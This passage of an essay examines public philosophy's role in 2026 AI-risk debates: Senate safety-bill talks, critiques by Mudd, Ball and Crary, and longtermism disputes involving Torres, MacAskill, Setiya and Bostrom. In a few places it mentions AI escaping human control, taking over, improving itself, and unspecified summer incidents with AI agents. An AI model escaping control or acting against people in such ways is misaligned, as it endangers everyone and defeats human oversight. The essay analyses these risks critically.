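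Even the resignation probably gets too much credit for what happened in the Senate. Two days later, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. They had probably begun work on it before 8 September. On 15 September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill of their own, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The next day, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding safety standards, citing the summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers (ARI, 2026).

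One essay did help set the agenda that month, but its author was a chief executive. Within a week of the resignation, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down, admit outside evaluators and agree on common safety standards. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, complained that nearly everyone suddenly agreed with him. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, had already attacked the essay for not going far enough. Amodei runs one of the companies he was asking to slow down, so his essay was news regardless of how good its argument was.

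On 18 September, when senators had already been negotiating for more than a week, The New York Times published its editorial under the headline "Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before. Let's Do It Again." The newspaper drew a comparison with the control of nuclear weapons after 1945 and concluded that "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to".

On 28 September the philosopher Sasha Mudd replied in Prospect with *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (Mudd, 2026). She objected that the words "once it decides to" leave out the hardest step, because a society has to recognise a danger before it can decide to restrain it. She drew on Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Anders thought that people had become able to make things whose effects they could not imagine, and he called this difference the "Promethean gap". People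 can know, for example, that a machine might kill millions and still not feel it. *Technological Totalitarianism*, in Political Theology, explains that the contrast in German is between *Herstellung* (production) and *Vorstellung* (imagination).

Mudd argued that AI widens the gap. "Loss of control over superintelligence" has no image like the mushroom cloud of nuclear war. Meanwhile, AI enthusiasts vividly describe a future of cured diseases, abundance and perhaps immortality, and some see any delay as causing avoidable deaths.

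This adds to the editorial, but the nuclear case also counts against it. Anders developed the idea for the bomb, and governments still agreed on some limits to nuclear weapons. If they did so in spite of the gap, it can't be as serious an obstacle as Mudd suggests. She could answer that Hiroshima gave people something to picture, and that AI has had no equivalent. But Coxon's warning alarmed a great many people even though it was abstract and gave them nothing to picture, which is also a difficulty for her argument. What came next fits her argument better, though the widest gap may be between being alarmed and doing something about it. On 29 September, the day after her essay, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the election. The News International had described a bill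 that already had three co-sponsors, which seems to have been premature.

The science writer Philip Ball took the opposite view in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 7 October 2026). He pointed out that Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing new, and was dismayed that so few journalists asked where their claims came from. He thought reporters assumed that the people who build AI must know best. In his view, the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else, and the fear of extinction serves that myth by implying that only a genius could make something so dangerous. He therefore wanted critics to challenge the framing rather than argue over probabilities, which he thought missed the point.

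Ball was also late to the debate. Lennard (2026) had already made a related case in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, with more emphasis on data centres, AI weapons and executives' fortunes.

Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on civilisation, and Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate. But a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true, so Ball also needs a reason to think that AI won't kill everyone. His account of the motive also fits some of the people badly. Coxon gave up his career in the industry, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom Ball discusses, left Google to speak more freely.

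Ball's own list of earlier warnings is a further problem for him, because it includes *Superintelligence*, which the philosopher Bostrom wrote at a university eight years before ChatGPT. The industry may have adopted the extinction story, but it didn't invent it. The dates from September show that Mudd and Ball didn't cause the Senate talks, but a philosophy book from 2014 could still have helped to convince the researchers whose warnings made the news in 2026.

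## The charge of low rigour and the dispute over longtermism

If a philosopher's book can help shape what AI researchers fear, it matters how well anyone checks what philosophers tell the public. Critics say nobody properly checks magazine essays. Editors seldom work on the problem the essay discusses, and a few thousand words leave room for only one or two objections, which the author chooses. Writer and magazine both gain from persuading readers, whether or not the argument is sound. In Schwitzgebel's charity experiment, arguments that answered objections raised no more money than arguments that didn't.

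Philosophy Talk's *Enlightenment Peddlers* makes a similar complaint about the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of podcasters and commentators, and extends it to other online outlets outside universities. It argues that they depend on popularity and have no effective way to sort good work from trash. This is too harsh on magazines that employ editors and fact-checkers, though these staff don't do the job of an academic referee.

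Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law at the University of Chicago, doubts that better arguments would help much. *The Paradoxes of Public Philosophy* (Leiter 2014) argues that philosophers enter public debates as experts but have no established conclusions about right and wrong to offer. They do have a method he calls "discursive hygiene", which consists of clarifying concepts, taking arguments apart and tracing what a claim implies. Leiter thinks this has almost no effect in public life because people form moral opinions through emotion and tribal loyalty. He therefore advises philosophers to learn from lawyers, who understand rhetoric.

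The op-ed experiments count against part of this, since Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction, but they don't show that readers followed the reasoning. In one of the charity studies, figures swayed readers who seem not to have understood them, which is roughly what Leiter would predict. His point about expertise fits AI risk less well, because whether machines will escape human control is largely a factual question, and events can show that a philosopher was wrong about such questions, as they did with Floridi's prediction.

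*Rigor or rhetoric* (2018), a published reply to Leiter, questions his evidence and suggests that philosophers can still move people by appealing to their self-image. Chan (2025), in *No dearth of philosophy*, argues from history that moral theory has helped to change the world. Her example is Frantz Fanon's *The Wretched of the Earth*, which came out of the Algerian war of independence and made Fanon a figurehead for activists. Chan insists that the book is a work of philosophy and not just a manifesto. Leiter could accept that and still say that it persuaded readers mostly through Fanon's anger.

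The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defended public philosophy in a manifesto for Daily Nous. *In defense of public philosophy* (2019), a blog post welcoming the manifesto, quotes his call for good philosophy in every form, from op-eds to tweets, and at every level. Nguyen accuses his profession of "pointing out tiny errors in each other's technique" while the world is in crisis. This is a good argument for writing more public philosophy, but it hardly answers the charge of low rigour, because somebody still has to tell good work from bad and some errors in technique are significant.

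Agnes Callard, another Chicago philosopher, made a different objection in the magazine The Point. She argued that public philosophers either give answers, which they have no special standing to do on political questions, or provide intellectual fun, which isn't philosophy. *Public Philosophy Is Good*, a 2019 reply on the APA Blog by Nancy McHugh and three other officers of the Public Philosophy Network, points out that someone who has studied how countries recover from civil war knows more about it than a person picked at random. It also cites George Yancy's column "Dear White America", in The Stone, as public philosophy that wasn't fun. Some readers sent Yancy death threats over it.

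The first answer is convincing, but it defends only philosophers who write about what they have studied. The second supports Leiter's position as much as the Network's, since he would expect hate mail when an argument challenges tribal loyalty. As an example of philosophy's benefits, the officers also cited the growth of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Two years later, Aeon published an attack on a view that many of the movement's leaders hold.

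### Why longtermists worry about AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders argue that future people matter, that there could be very many of them, and that actions taken today can make their lives better.

Estimates of how many people could live in the future can be enormous. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya (2022) imagines humanity lasting another million years, like a typical mammal species, with a tenth of today's population. If those 800 million people live for a century each, that makes 10,000 successive lifetimes, or 8 trillion people. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposes that our supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, which gives 10²³ people at once. If each life lasts a century, or about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, every second of delay in settling those stars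 loses more than 10¹³ possible lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed for anyone who wants to maximise the number of good lives, even though the argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future could last just one billion, then cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of that future.

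Longtermists prioritise AI because they think it might kill everyone or make bad values permanent, perhaps within decades. They also think that few people work on the problem, so each extra person can make a large difference. By their own estimate in 2021, they spent about $200 million a year on all their causes, while philanthropists gave at least $5 billion to fight climate change.

People can worry about AI without accepting longtermism. If Hubinger is right that AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade, the expected death toll is over 800 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Refuting longtermism would remove one argument for taking AI risk seriously, but it would not weaken this one.

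### Torres and the missing words

The philosopher Émile Torres attacked longtermism in Aeon in October 2021. Torres had earlier written about existential risk with much more sympathy for the people who study it. The essay argued that longtermists want far more than a decent life for future generations. They want humanity to fulfil its "potential", which Torres took to mean redesigning human beings, settling space and creating as much total happiness as possible. Compared with that goal, a disaster that kills millions but leaves humanity able to recover looks minor, and Torres thought this explained why longtermists worry too little about climate change. Torres also argued that the goal could seem to excuse terrible acts, and that the programme was self-defeating because the technology it needs is the most likely cause of extinction.

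A long reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, accused Torres of quoting selectively. In the most important case, Torres quoted Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", but the sentence in *Astronomical Waste* begins "For standard utilitarians". It is about what follows for people who judge actions by how much wellbeing they produce.

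The reply's criticism of the quotation is correct: Torres turned a conditional claim into a command to everybody, and Aeon's readers could not have known. But its description of the paper as merely exploring one theory goes too far. Bostrom also writes that utilitarians are not the only ones who should strongly oppose the waste of possible lives, and that some mixed ethical views lead to a similar conclusion. He makes an exception for people who care only about those who already exist or will exist anyway. He thinks they should weigh safety against speed, because faster progress might save some of those people from dying of old age.

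Torres made a similar cut elsewhere. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes the collapse of civilisation as a recoverable setback for humanity as a whole, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quoted this phrase but left out the next sentence, which suggests that perhaps we should view both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". The phrase is callous even in context, but the omitted sentence bears directly on whether Bostrom thinks such massacres matter. A referee who knew the papers would probably have caught both cuts, but a fact-checker who only confirmed that Bostrom wrote the quoted words might not have.

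Some of Torres's objections survive all this. In *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, which answers an earlier short book by Torres, Haydn Belfield grants that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are correct but argues that they don't apply to newer versions of longtermism. The hardest objection to answer is that longtermism may set no limit on what can be done to protect a future worth trillions of lives. The forum reply points to longtermist writing against fanaticism and to the many longtermists who aren't utilitarians. These are good answers, because someone who thinks people have rights can value the far future without being willing to kill for it.

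Another argument in the reply is that longtermists are unusually careful not to cause harm. That was never strong evidence, and it looked weaker after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been a major donor to longtermist causes. The conviction doesn't show that longtermism caused the fraud, but a moral theory shouldn't have to rely on its supporters' good character.

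The reply also only partly answers Torres's point about "potential". It says that longtermists disagree about what a good future would be and want to leave the choice to later generations. But the definition of existential risk includes any permanent and drastic loss of desirable development, and nobody can apply it without some view of what is desirable. The reply's case on climate is stronger than Torres's. Torres never argued that climate change would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and someone can decline to call it existential and still think it terrible.

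### Whether extra happy people make the world better

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, took the case for longtermism to a much larger audience in August 2022 with the book *What We Owe the Future* and an essay in the New York Times. The book was a best-seller, and Crary (2023) lists a New Yorker profile, a review on the cover of Time and an appearance on The Daily Show. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, joked about the scale of the publicity campaign.

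Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, answered in Boston Review on 15 August. The disagreement was about whether adding happy people makes the world better. Many people think it is good to make people happy, but that creating more happy people is neither good nor bad in itself.

MacAskill argues that this neutral view leads to a contradiction. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child who will get migraines, or wait a few months and have a different child who won't. If adding a person is neutral, having either child is as good as having none. The two options must then be equally good, but waiting is plainly better.

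The argument works only if "neutral" means "exactly as good". Someone choosing between careers in law and music may think neither is better, and still think so when the law firm offers another $100. If the careers had been exactly equal, the $100 would have settled it. Having a child and having none may be hard to compare in the same way, in which case the contradiction disappears. The drawback of this answer is that it may also imply that adding a person while slightly harming somebody else is no worse than doing nothing. MacAskill's side has drawbacks too. If the total amount of happiness is what counts, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion.

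MacAskill is right that neutrality is harder to state than it sounds, and Setiya is right to resist calculations that assume a disputed premise. City Journal counts Setiya among the critics who find longtermism inhumane, and quotes his view that morality "rests on our common humanity". Another view, quoted in Long Now Boston's discussion of longtermism, is to care about continuing the human story rather than about the number of lives in it. On that view extinction would still be a disaster, but its badness would not be measured in trillions of lives.

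For AI risk, whether adding happy people has value matters most if AI kills everyone. If it has no value, the loss is limited to the 8 billion people alive and whatever they cared about, and excludes the trillions who would have followed. If AI instead leaves people alive under a permanent tyranny, there will be future people, and their suffering counts on either view.

Setiya's essay also contains a slip near the beginning, where it puts the people now alive at roughly 15 per cent of all humans who have ever lived. The usual rough estimate is that about 100 billion people have ever been born, so the 8 billion now alive are about 8 per cent. His argument doesn't depend on the figure.

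### Whether MacAskill hid the stronger view

In *The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review of MacAskill's book in the journal Democracy, Reich and Manuali accuse him of weakening his argument to sell it. In a 2019 paper, MacAskill and Hilary Greaves defended "strong longtermism" and wrote that people choosing what to do can often "simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, except to break ties. A later draft omitted the passage, and MacAskill told a reporter that he and Greaves had feared it was misleading. The book defends only the milder claim that the long-run future is one key priority among others.

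The best evidence for a public relations motive is a 2019 forum post by MacAskill. He recommended using "longtermism", without a qualifier, for the mild view because that view appealed to the public and to decision-makers, while even supporters found the strong view unintuitive. He added that "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve" if most people accepted the mild view.

This shows that MacAskill thought about marketing, not that he deceived readers. He sets out both views in an appendix to the book and says which one he is defending. Philosophers also have a good reason to argue from the weakest premise that supports their conclusion, because more people can accept it. Reich and Manuali themselves hold that the mild view leads mostly to common-sense conclusions, so it is hard to see what radical policy MacAskill was hiding. Their criticism is fairer as a complaint about prominence,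 since readers who want to know where his reasoning might lead shouldn't have to look in an appendix.

### Who sees the reply

Aeon's readers were unlikely to learn about the missing words in Torres's essay, because the correction appeared on a forum for people who mostly knew longtermism already. One commenter there suggested rewriting the reply for Aeon or Current Affairs, where Torres had published a similar piece. Another worried that this would just lead more people to read the original. A third, a longtermist who thought little of Torres's essay, objected that trying to hide criticism because the stakes are so high was the kind of reasoning Torres had warned about. The third commenter had the better argument, and the fact that Aeon's readers had already seen the quotations was a practical reason to agree.

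In the other disputes, too, the replies appeared in a different outlet from the original. Callard wrote in The Point, and her critics answered on the APA's blog. MacAskill wrote in the New York Times, and Setiya answered in Boston Review. Journals print replies and rejoinders, sometimes in the same issue, but they don't always do so and can be slow. Leiter's paper came out in the Indian Journal of Legal Theory in 2016, and the reply appeared two years later in a different journal.

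Boston Review's forums do better than any of these. The magazine prints responses beside the lead essay, as it did in 2024 for Evgeny Morozov's essay on AI, so anyone who finds the argument also finds the objections. The editors choose who responds, which gives them a good deal of power, but this remedy takes less effort than peer review and could work for most magazines.

### Crary's charge of ideological cover

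Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, revives several of Torres's complaints and directs them at the AI industry in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a public talk on 17 April (Crary, 2026). She argues that longtermism makes AI companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability in most or all domains, look like philanthropy. In her view, it also makes the harms AI does now, such as bias, exploited workers and huge energy use, look small compared with a glorious future.

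As part of her case, she traces longtermism to the transhumanists, who want to use technology to free people from disease, ageing and the limits of human intelligence. Bostrom moved in their circles in the 1990s and, in her account, made their ideas respectable among academic philosophers. The books by MacAskill and his Oxford colleague Toby Ord then left transhumanism out. She also notes that the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, received $14 million from Elon Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2022, she adds, Musk called *Astronomical Waste* "likely the most important paper ever written".

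As with Ball's account of the industry's motives, none of this shows that the idea is false, but Crary separately argues against longtermism as a moral theory. She objects to the Repugnant Conclusion and argues that adding up wellbeing from an abstract viewpoint hides injustices that people can see only by studying history and institutions. This second objection is serious for anyone who thinks a calculation can replace such study, but has less force against a longtermist who uses both.

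The best reply to her main charge is that longtermism does little to justify what AI companies are doing. The paper Musk praised concludes that safety is worth millions of years of delay. If the companies took it seriously, they would have a reason to slow down. According to Bostrom, people who care only about those already alive are more tempted to hurry, because those now alive might then live to enjoy the benefits.

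Crary's own example counts against her claim that "doomers", the people who fear AI will end humanity, take building AGI to be more important than justice and the environment. She names Eliezer Yudkowsky as the extreme doomer, yet reports that he wants to halt AI research and would destroy rogue data centres by airstrike, even at the risk of nuclear war. That proposal does not serve the interests of companies that own data centres. She also says that doomers often try to block regulation of AI's other harms, but the remark she quotes in support only ranks those harms as less serious than a takeover and doesn't mention regulation. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction didn't make people stop caring about present harms.

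A narrower version of her charge is much stronger. Some founders of AI companies presented themselves as the people who would build AGI safely, and their fear of less careful rivals gave them a reason to keep going. Coxon described the same reasoning when he left Anthropic. Philosophers who wrote about safe superintelligence helped make that story believable, even if many of them would have preferred that nobody build such a system.

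Crary also doubts that the danger is coming. She defines agency as the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should, and she sees no clear reason to expect language models to develop it. She compares hopes that it will simply emerge to religious belief. But companies already use language models as agents in the ordinary sense. These systems divide a goal into steps, write and run programs, detect failures and try other approaches, often for hours without help. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September cited incidents with agents of this kind.

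Crary could reply that none of this is reflection in her sense, and she may be right. But she argues from the lack of reflection that models won't improve themselves and set off explosive progress, and self-improvement doesn't require reflection in that sense. A system that can write code, test it and keep what works can help to build a better system without considering what it ought to believe.
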